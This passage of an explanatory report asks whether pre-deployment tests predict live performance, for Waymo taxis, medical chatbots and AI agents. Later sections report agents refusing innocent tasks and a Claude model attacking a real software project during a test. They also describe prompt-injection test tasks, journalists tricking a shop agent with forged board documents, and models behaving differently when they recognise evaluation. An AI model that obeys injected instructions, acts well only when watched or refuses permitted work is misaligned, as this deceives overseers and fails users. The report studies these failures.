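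Reviewers weigh the twelve results together rather than using a formula. Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can yet combine such different risks into a single number. One poor result does not automatically stop a release, although single events have blocked entire deployments in the past.

Each method has an owner, who runs it and reports the results. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which approves the targets before each round of evaluation, then makes the decision. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo had already committed to delaying a launch until it had dealt with any critical issues.

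Besides saying yes or no, the board can exclude dense fog, release software to part of the fleet first, cap total mileage or allow fewer miles in one city than another. For instance, two cities may both have rainfall within the permitted range, but one may get much more rain, which makes its risk harder to predict. A cap limits the harm if the prediction is wrong. If the true rate could be as high as two injury crashes per million miles, a 500,000-mile cap keeps the expected number to one at most.

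The paper gives no numerical targets, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the process is. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree on minimum standards, but only after they settle which measures to use. The people who approve a release all work for Waymo, as does the separate team that writes the safety case, the structured argument that the process is sound. However, outside auditors have examined parts of it.

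### The crash record by city

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table gives crashes in which anyone was injured, regardless of who was at fault.

| | Driverless miles | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
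| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The overall reduction of 82% depends heavily on San Francisco, which accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the crashes that human drivers would have had. Without San Francisco, the reduction would be about 73%. Waymo's rate varies much less between cities than the human rate. Its taxis have more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but the reduction is larger in San Francisco because the human benchmark there is more than three times as high as in Phoenix. The percentage reduction could therefore be smaller in a new city with safer human drivers, even if the taxis drove just as well.

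The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's taxis had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions and 93% fewer with pedestrians, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear collisions (88 compared with an expected 169). Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of the taxis' injury crashes. The overall reduction would probably be smaller in a city where they account for a larger share of human drivers' crashes.

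Results for the worst crashes are much less certain in the newer cities. Across all five areas, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three instead of 58. For Atlanta it reports 100% fewer, but human drivers would have had only about two. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having no such crashes over that distance.

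Waymo publishes these comparisons only for places where it has driven enough miles. Waymo was giving paid rides in 11 American cities in mid-2026, according to NetChoice, a technology industry group, so the table leaves out about half of them, including the newest. The figures also combine data from every software release the company has used for driverless rides, and cannot show how the cars performed in their first month in Atlanta.

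### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo calculates human crash rates from police crash records and mileage estimates in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on the types of road it covers. It then adjusts for where in each city its taxis drive. Suppose human drivers have eight injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving downtown, their citywide average is 3.2. If the taxis do 60% of theirs downtown, they should be compared with a human rate of 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6. The same weighted sum can predict a failure rate in a new place.

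The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are generally higher late at night. The mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot tell how many miles people drive at each hour. If its taxis do a larger share of their driving at night than ordinary cars do, the benchmark is too low and understates the taxis' advantage, while a smaller share would mean it overstates that advantage. The record also contains almost no driving in snow, so it is weak evidence of how the taxis would perform in a Denver winter.

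Because many crashes by human drivers are not reported to the police, Waymo adjusts the injury crash rate for human drivers upward. It uses a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, though the true share may differ between cities. Without this adjustment, the taxis' overall injury crash rate would still be about 74% lower than that of human drivers, instead of 82%.

The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers because Waymo wants to measure its effect on traffic as it is now. A city that expects driverless taxis to replace professional drivers may prefer to compare the taxis with those drivers. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, quotes an Impact NYC report that concluded Waymo had fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet but a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Miller rejects that conclusion. With only about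 three serious crashes in Waymo's five-city record, small changes in what counts as serious could greatly alter the result.

The strongest outside support comes from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. The paper covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. It found 68% fewer crashes than for human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own result.

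The city results look quite different, however. IIHS found that Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and only 35% fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo reports its largest reduction in injuries. The two analyses can both be right because they cover different periods and IIHS included crashes that only damaged property. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes. Waymo had only begun limited operation there in 2024, and the sample was too small to show whether its first months were worse than later ones.

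### Koopman's criticism

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, thinks Waymo's statistical claims are overstated. He says it will take years to learn how driverless cars affect safety at scale, and that Waymo's results would not apply to other companies. Until then, he expects people to judge the cars by individual incidents, even if that is not the best way to minimise total harm. Federal investigators already look at some individual incidents, and opened two investigations after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

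Waymo responds to similar criticism on its safety page, though it does not name Koopman. It argues that how certain a comparison is depends mainly on how many miles its own cars have driven and how large the difference is, so 271 million miles is not too few just because Americans drive trillions a year. Waymo also argues that its cars could not have such low crash rates if they were unable to handle most of the difficult situations that human drivers meet. Favarò and colleagues consider the choice between overall statistics and single events a false one, and their twelve criteria cover both.

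Waymo's case is stronger on injuries, particularly since IIHS reached nearly the same figure. Koopman's caution about deaths is justified, and Waymo itself says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Dangerous behaviour that usually causes no crash also takes a long time to show up in the crash record. If a car that illegally passes a stopped school bus has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a child, a fleet could do this 50 times and still have a 95% chance of hitting nobody.

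The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* responds to the complaint that driverless cars make mistakes no person would make, such as driving into floodwater. It argues that human and driverless cars should be judged by how often they do something dangerous. That standard is fair, but it requires data on dangerous acts that caused no crash, which are much scarcer than crash data. Even for crashes, IIHS president David Harkey does not think the current federal data system is good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion.

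### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. Waymo's cars usually stopped, but in autumn 2025 some set off again too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, gives the cause.

The cars already had a feature that made them move if they were blocking a priority vehicle, such as a bus. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and made it drive on. The feature had not caused this behaviour before, so testing it and the prediction method separately might not have revealed the problem. The fault did not depend on the cars being in a new city, because the release changed how they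 drove in places they already served.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then it had received 12 related citations, but no collisions had occurred. Its Safety Board decided on a formal recall on 2 December. This kind of recall is a legal notice of a defect and does not require the cars to return to a garage.

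Cameras on Austin's school buses helped to show how often Waymo's driverless taxis were illegally passing stopped buses. Koopman wrote in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that video had caught this dozens of times, and he suspected many more cases where buses carry no cameras. He also mentioned credible reports from Atlanta. A city with no recorded violations may have no way of recording them, so a supplier that compares cities by their complaints could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

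Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). In at least one violation, on 12 January 2026, a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. The update had passed Waymo's validation, but a test based on one known cause can miss other causes of the same mistake.

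Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. According to the district's police chief, Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and "respectfully declined to stop operating". A temporary limit on hours would have been a modest precaution to protect children, but it would have taken taxis off the road at busy times and sent some passengers to human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally.

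### Flooded roads

Waymo restricted its service after a flood. On 20 April 2026, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The failure was therefore in how the software responded to the water, and the car would have passed a test that only checked whether it could detect floodwater.

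The recall covered 3,791 cars and software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for four years. The fleet did most of its driving in Phoenix and California, where deep water on fast roads is rare. Such a weakness can matter much more when a service moves to a wetter city.

Waymo had no permanent fix ready, so on the day of the incident it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. These restrictions did not require teaching the software a new skill, but a car still got stranded in Atlanta in May 2026.

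A restriction like this works only if the company can tell in time where floods will occur. Heavy rain can flood one underpass and leave the next street passable, and a blocked drain may not appear on any map. The company can stop service whenever heavy rain is a risk, which cancels many journeys that would have been safe, or it can limit the restriction to the likeliest places and times, and miss some floods. Either way, the cars still need to stop at deep water that nobody predicted.

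### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars had a new problem on freeways in the two areas where they had driven the most. In April 2026, six of them in Phoenix drove past signs marking freeway ramps as closed and into planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them.

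On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Better information about closed ramps would probably not have helped a car already on the freeway and choosing between lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

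In ABC7 San Francisco's *Trapped in a haywire Waymo* (2026), passenger Elliot Slade described signs, lights and cones, and said that his Waymo went through the cones "and then sped up straight away". A highway patrol officer began to chase it.

Waymo's broader remedy in June included new software that recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. The company also gave remote staff more ways to help. It began updating the cars on 16 June and returning them to freeways on 25 June.

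The fix did not prevent eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The next day, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder as it tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and issued a new recall covering 4,488 cars. As of 30 November, it had no permanent remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in this recall.

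Road tests can easily miss a mistake this rare. Engineers can simulate many more construction zones, but they have to anticipate how crews will place the cones.

The closed-lane incidents also came in clusters, with 15 of the 24 in April, May, October and November happening on three days. The cars run nearly identical software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next is likely to as well. Waymo therefore needs to test a fix at many different closures, not with many cars passing the same one.

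None of this affected the 82% figure, because the human benchmark excludes freeways and Waymo had driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. A city that allowed freeway service based on the published record would have been relying on evidence from ordinary streets.

### Police hand signals

Waymo's other November recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal, the car followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers says the fault was that a car could stop for a hand signal but then fail to stay stopped. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

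A junction with no visible officer looks the same whether or not an officer told the car to stop five seconds earlier, so the software has to keep track of the instruction rather than judge only the present view. A test must also include the whole sequence, in which the officer gives a signal, disappears behind a lorry and comes back into view, because a car could recognise every hand signal in short clips and still mishandle the sequence.

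Officers direct traffic only occasionally, for example after a crash or at a large event, so even a long test period may include few encounters with them. More miles of ordinary driving would not help much. Waymo could stage these encounters on a closed course before it enters a city, and vary the gestures, the uniforms and what blocks the view.

### Outside the United States

All the crash results and recalls above come from American roads. Waymo has also taken its cars to Tokyo, where human drivers began collecting data in them in April 2025, according to a Reuters report cited in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026). In the five American cities, Waymo described its first step as comparing its software's driving with an established baseline. Starting with human drivers in Tokyo suggests that Waymo expected to need local data before its software could drive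 there.

Cars in Japan drive on the left, so they must cross oncoming traffic to turn right rather than left. Road signs and markings also differ, and traffic officers may use different gestures. Reweighting the American results would not be enough to predict how the taxis will perform in Japan, because some of these situations do not occur on American roads.

Waymo's cars would also have to be compared with human drivers in the new city. Waymo advises against using even the American national average as a benchmark, because crash rates vary so much from place to place. Suppose human drivers in Tokyo had one injury crash per million miles. If Waymo matched its American rate of 0.67 there, its rate would be only 33% lower than that of human drivers, even though its taxis would be just as safe as they are in the United States.

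## Do tests of chatbots and AI agents predict live use?

A chatbot's supplier can't list most of the situations it is likely to meet, as Waymo can for its taxis, because users can type anything, and what they type next depends on what the chatbot has just told them. In one large experiment, language models named a relevant medical condition in about 95% of test cases when tested alone, but people who consulted the same models did so in only about a third of cases. Some newer systems have done much better with real patients, partly because they interview the user and partly because the researchers measured something easier.

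### Why chatbots and agents are harder to test

A language model produces text in response to text. A chatbot is a language model with standing instructions from the supplier, such as to discuss only health. An agent can also use tools, for example to search a database or send an email. Eye-screening software receives a photograph of a known kind and returns one of a few answers, but a health chatbot may receive a careful medical history, a single word or a question about someone else's child, and it can reply in countless ways.

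This makes it hard to use the weighted sum that predicts a taxi's failure rate in a new city. Even if the supplier could sort conversations into kinds, the failure rate within each kind would still depend on how people write. The model has a much easier task when someone with a headache and a stiff neck mentions both than when they mention only the headache.

The supplier can also change the model, the instructions or the tools at any time, even during a study, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the version fixed. Old results can understate or overstate how well a service works now. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) presents a test built from 211 mistakes by models in medical conversations, all confirmed by medical experts. On several measures, newer models such as GPT-5.2 passed questions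 that older ones had failed. But an update that fixes those mistakes may introduce others.

### Models alone and models with the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, with conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain. They revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

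The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. They randomly assigned each to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants imagined having the symptoms, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

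| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

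The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that the control group succeeded in slightly under half of cases. The groups did not differ significantly on the level of care.

Information got lost in both directions between participants and models. When participants described the symptoms in their own words, the models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when given the full scenario. Participants then left about half of those correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in the final answers, 39% were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

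Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in similar terms, but GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The person who got the right advice had written that the headache came on suddenly and was the worst ever, according to The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

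Standard tests would not have predicted these results. The researchers gave the models 236 relevant questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and the models usually reached the 60% pass mark for humans. In several scenarios, a model scored over 80% on the matching exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls a closely related problem "the preformulation gap", because somebody has already put a test case into words before the model sees it.

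The team also replaced the participants with simulated patients, which is a cheap way for a supplier to test a chatbot in conversation. GPT-4o played each patient, with instructions to use everyday language and claim no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, well above the rate for real people. They were also too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. Scenarios that were easy for simulated patients were not reliably easy for people, and the two groups' success rates at naming conditions were unrelated across scenarios.

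The participants were not ill, and each could reread a clear description of the symptoms. A frightened person with a real headache might write a worse message, or might take more care because the answer matters. All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better too.

### Newer models and real patients

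Benchmarks of newer models only partly show how well the models will work in live use. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared GPT-5.5 with two other models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes rated urgent problems as less urgent than they were. The study had no real users, so it did not measure how often people would leave out a crucial symptom.

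Asking good questions is a separate skill. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models had to interview a patient before giving a diagnosis. In 30% of failures, the model never asked the few questions that human reviewers considered decisive, such as whether a patient with possible heart failure gets breathless when lying flat. In another 40%, the model had gathered enough information but still gave a vague answer. Stronger models failed less often but made much the same kinds of mistakes.

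*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a better interview improves a chatbot's diagnoses. The study randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version was told only to stick to health, so the user led the conversation. The other four asked follow-up questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were about 28% more accurate on average. Versions that used the standard questions doctors learn in training got 78% of cases right, and versions that chose their own questions got 72%, a difference that could be due to chance.

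Because the researchers assigned users at random, this is good evidence that the design of the conversation affects accuracy. It also supports Bean and colleagues' explanation that people don't know which symptoms to mention. The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, although the clinicians could not ask their own questions or examine the users.

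The 34% and 78% accuracy figures measure different things, so they don't show that accuracy with real users has risen. Breda and colleagues counted a case as correct if the right diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five. The closest figure in Bean and colleagues' study is the 66% to 73% of conversations in which the model named a relevant condition, but the standards for a correct answer still differed. The accuracy figures for Fitbit users don't show whether people recognised the right diagnosis in the list or sought the right care. In the earlier study, about half of the correct suggestions were lost at that stage.

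The result held up fairly well in a different group of Americans. Breda and colleagues collected 1,509 more cases from a general survey panel, whose members had a noticeably different mix of illnesses. An automatic grader scored the chatbot at 73% for this group and 78% for the Fitbit users. Both figures cover only people who reported a diagnosis from a health professional. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 Fitbit users did so, and the chatbot's accuracy may have been higher or lower for the rest.

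### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google's AMIE, a chatbot for medical interviews, had previously talked mainly to actors playing patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports its first trial with patients in a clinic. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Boston practice chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. It asked about their symptoms and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received a transcript.

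A physician watched every conversation over a video link and could stop it if there was a risk of harm, but none had to. By the rule of three, with no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. Physicians commented in three cases, once to correct AMIE when it described a patient's past operation as upcoming.

Researchers reviewed the patients' records eight weeks later. Of the 98 patients who attended their appointments, AMIE had listed the final diagnosis for 90% and ranked it first for 56%. Blinded reviewers rated AMIE's diagnosis lists and treatment plans about as highly as the doctors' overall, but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had the advantage of medical records, physical examinations and AMIE's transcript.

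The 90% may be slightly too high. No diagnostic test confirmed the diagnosis for 52 patients, so their recorded diagnoses mostly reflected the judgement of a doctor who may have read AMIE's suggestions first. The figure also covers two versions of the service. Halfway through the study, AMIE became too slow, so the team replaced its model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected only a minimal loss of quality, but the study was too small to check this precisely.

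The trial excluded pregnant women, people with mental health complaints and anyone whose main language was not English. Participants also needed a laptop or desktop computer, because the supervising physician had to see the screen. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits in the period, and the 140 eligible people who agreed to take part were younger than its usual patients. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, so the trial provides no evidence on whether AMIE can recognise one. In Bean and colleagues' study, people tended to underestimate how urgent their symptoms were.

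Actors' ratings were also a somewhat misleading guide to what patients think of AMIE. Real patients rated their conversations lower than actors had in earlier studies, and fewer than half felt that AMIE was honest and trustworthy. Google has since tested a version that uses video, again with actors, and still describes it as a research system. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a trial with the American provider Included Health that will recruit patients nationwide and compare AI with standard practice.

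### Other languages and local practice

A chatbot can speak a language well and still give advice that is wrong for the country. In one of Bean and colleagues' British conversations, the model recommended calling part of an American phone number and then "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) examined a system that checked patients' medicines in England's health service. Of 178 failures, only 25 were factual errors, such as invented information or gaps in knowledge of drugs. A medical exam would catch few of the rest, which came from poor judgement of the situation, including 30 that involved misunderstanding how health care works in practice.

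In July 2025, an international network of government AI safety institutes tested AI agents in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise. The 156 tasks in each language tested whether agents would assist with fraud or leak private information. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to send data or money to a stranger. In a third group, the request was innocent but easy to handle unsafely, for example by posting a text that contained a password.

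The institutes tested two unnamed models as agents, and human annotators judged whether each had acted safely. The larger model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 14% to 35%. Only the larger model did slightly better in English overall, and that advantage disappeared in some kinds of task. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so small differences between languages could be due to chance. Each agent also tried each task only once.

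The low pass rates partly reflect agents that refused innocent requests or could not use the tools to carry them out, which also counted as failures, rather than dangerous behaviour. Agents working in English failed to complete about 30% of the innocent tasks, and some failures in other languages came from translation. For example, if a task refers to a customer by a translated name but the database still has the English one, the agent cannot find the customer. Seah and colleagues conclude that translators have to check a test's tools and tasks together.

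Automatic grading was also less reliable in some languages. The institutes had two other models grade the agents and compared the results with human annotators' grades. One model's grades differed from the humans' on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other's on 23% to 41%, with the most differences in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The models were usually too lenient because they missed subtle signs of harm. A supplier that relies on an automatic grader when it expands to Kenya or southern India could therefore conclude that an unsafe agent is safe.

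The earlier *MAPS* (2025) points more clearly to a language gap. It translated four widely used agent benchmarks into eleven languages and found that agents completed fewer tasks and were less secure when the input was not in English. The institutes' exercise doesn't contradict this, since it was too small and noisy to detect a modest gap. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later joint exercise by the network as of November 2026.

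Both studies mainly used tasks translated from English, which test whether an agent can cope with the language but not whether it can handle common local requests and frauds. Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks of its own for the exercise. Writing tasks locally is probably the better method, but ten are too few to estimate a failure rate. Suppliers adapt AI tutors and clinical tools to local needs, and testing those adaptations also requires local tasks.

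### Simulated customers and repeated success

Suppliers often test office and customer-service agents in simulated workplaces, where mistakes have no real consequences. A well-known example is tau-bench, which the AI company Sierra released in 2024. The agent plays a customer-service worker for a shop or airline and gets the company's rules and tools for looking up and changing orders or bookings. A second language model plays the customer, with a script that might tell it to request a keyboard exchange and accept a refund only if the exchange is impossible.

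When the conversation ends, the test compares the company's database with the correct final version. An agent that was polite but refunded the wrong order fails. This makes grading cheap and objective, so testers can run the same task many times. They can then calculate how often the agent would succeed on every one of k tries, a measure known as pass^k. If there are N tasks and p_i is the chance of success on task i, then:

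pass^k = (1/N) × Σ p_i^k

Multiplying a probability below one by itself makes it smaller, so pass^k falls as k rises unless the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task. How quickly it falls depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. The agents in this table are made up, and each succeeds on 80% of single tries.

| Chance of success on each task | 1 try | 2 tries | 4 tries | 8 tries |
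|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 80% | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| 100% on half of the tasks, 60% on the rest | 80% | 68% | 56% | 51% |
| 100% on four-fifths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Testers don't know the true probability of success on each task, so they estimate pass^k by running the task n times and counting the successes, c. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, or C(c,k) / C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If six of eight runs succeed, the estimate of pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%.

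In the original shop tests, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single tries, but it succeeded on all eight tries for fewer than 25% of tasks. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have succeeded on all eight tries for only 2% of them. It must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and inconsistent on many others.

If a shop's AI agent always fails at exchanges, a short test will reveal this and the shop can send exchanges to its staff. If the agent fails at 40% of exchanges for no obvious reason, a single test run has a 60% chance of missing the problem. In live use, the shop would get the same request thousands of times, and many customers would get the wrong result.

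Newer models are far more reliable on such tests. By the end of 2025, the best passed more than 95% of the telephone-company tasks in tau-bench's successor. But an agent with a 98% chance of passing each task would pass eight times in a row only 85% of the time.

A fixed marking scheme can also penalise a capable agent for finding a solution the test did not expect. In one airline task, the company's rules did not allow changes to the cheapest tickets, and the test expected the agent to refuse. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found that the rules allowed the customer to upgrade the ticket and then change it, but the test counted this as a failure. The score cannot show whether a real airline would have welcomed the extra revenue or objected to the loophole.

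The simulated customers are a weakness too. They follow scripts, so a test includes a customer who lies about an order only if the testers thought of that lie. The experiment with simulated patients also suggests that simulated customers vary less than real ones.

### A shop with real customers

Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs tried a similar job in simulation and in live use. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, a simulation from early 2025, an agent runs a vending machine, orders stock and sets prices. A formula sets how many drinks customers buy at each price. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turned $500 into about $2,200 on average over five runs, although some went badly wrong.

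In spring 2025, the two companies had a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The agent searched for suppliers, set prices and took requests from staff over a messaging service, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves. The agent started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

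Most of the losses came from situations that the simulation's formula could not produce. Employees talked the agent into discounts and free items. When one asked for tungsten cubes, the agent stocked up on them and sold them at a loss. It also ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15 online, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. At one point it claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

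In the second phase, which Anthropic reported on in December 2025, the shop had newer Claude models, better tools for tracking stock and customers, and a second agent that acted as its chief executive. It also expanded to New York and London. The shop then rarely had a week with a loss. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to fixed procedures, such as having the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. The chief executive agent was less useful, since it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

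Customers still found new weaknesses. The agent was willing to sign a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price, until someone pointed out that such contracts are illegal in the United States. After reports of theft, it offered an employee a job as a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. When the *Wall Street Journal* had a version of the shop in its newsroom that year, journalists persuaded the agent to give away most of its stock, including a games console. They used forged documents to convince it that the board had suspended its chief executive.

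The simulation and the shop are hard to compare directly because their models, tools and rules differed. The second phase changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much each change helped. The customers were also unusual, because Anthropic's staff and the journalists enjoyed trying to trick the agent. Ordinary office workers might mostly have made normal purchases. But a public service will have some users who want to trick it, particularly if they can make money from it, and a simulation without such users will overstate how well the service performs. Anthropic has released several stronger models since then, so the losses in 2025 are a poor guide to how much a current agent would lose.

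### When a model recognises a test

Even a realistic test can mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.92 for people. Simulated tools and implausible requests can reveal to a model that it is being tested.

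A model that recognizes a test can look worse as well as better than it would in real use. In the safety institutes' exercise, one task told the agent to create a false identity and apply for a US Social Security number. The agent did so, but described the task as an exercise and warned against doing such things in real life. It might have refused in real use, in which case the test overstated the danger. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in English where an agent seemed to recognize that it was in a simulation. They attribute many of these to unrealistic tools, which testers can fix.

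Suppliers worry more about the opposite case, where a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. Suppose a model acts harmfully in 1% of the situations it classifies as tests and 10% of those it classifies as real. If it correctly classifies 80% of tests, its measured failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. If it misclassifies 5% of real situations as tests, its failure rate in live use is 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% ≈ 9.6%, more than three times the measured rate. More tests of the same kind would make the supplier more confident in the 2.8% figure without correcting it.

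These percentages are made up, and the real ones are hard to measure. Researchers can count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. But the count may miss cases where the model detects a test without writing so, and it may include cases where what the model writes has no effect on its behaviour. Researchers therefore also change the evidence the model has about whether it is being tested, and check whether its behaviour changes.

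In July 2026, a Claude model attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test. The UK AI Security Institute later replayed the scenario and published the results in October. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. This is evidence against the explanation that the model attacked only because it thought nobody could get hurt, although it may not have believed what the institute told it.

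Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. They may be safer, or they may have held back because they recognised the test, and these two results alone don't show which. The findings also come from a single scenario in which the model had internet access and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. They show that a model can do serious harm under those conditions, but not how often one would do so while answering customers or booking appointments.

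## Does fitting a service to local conditions help?

If a service does badly in a new place, its supplier or deployer can adapt it. This local design takes three forms: moving the cutoff at which the service acts, retraining the model on local data, and changing the routine around the service. Moving the cutoff and retraining have improved results on local cases, sometimes by a lot. Changing the routine can determine whether staff act on the service's advice at all, although two studies at clinics in Kenya found no significant difference in how patients fared. Each of these changes creates a combination of service and routine that nobody has tested.

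### Moving the cutoff

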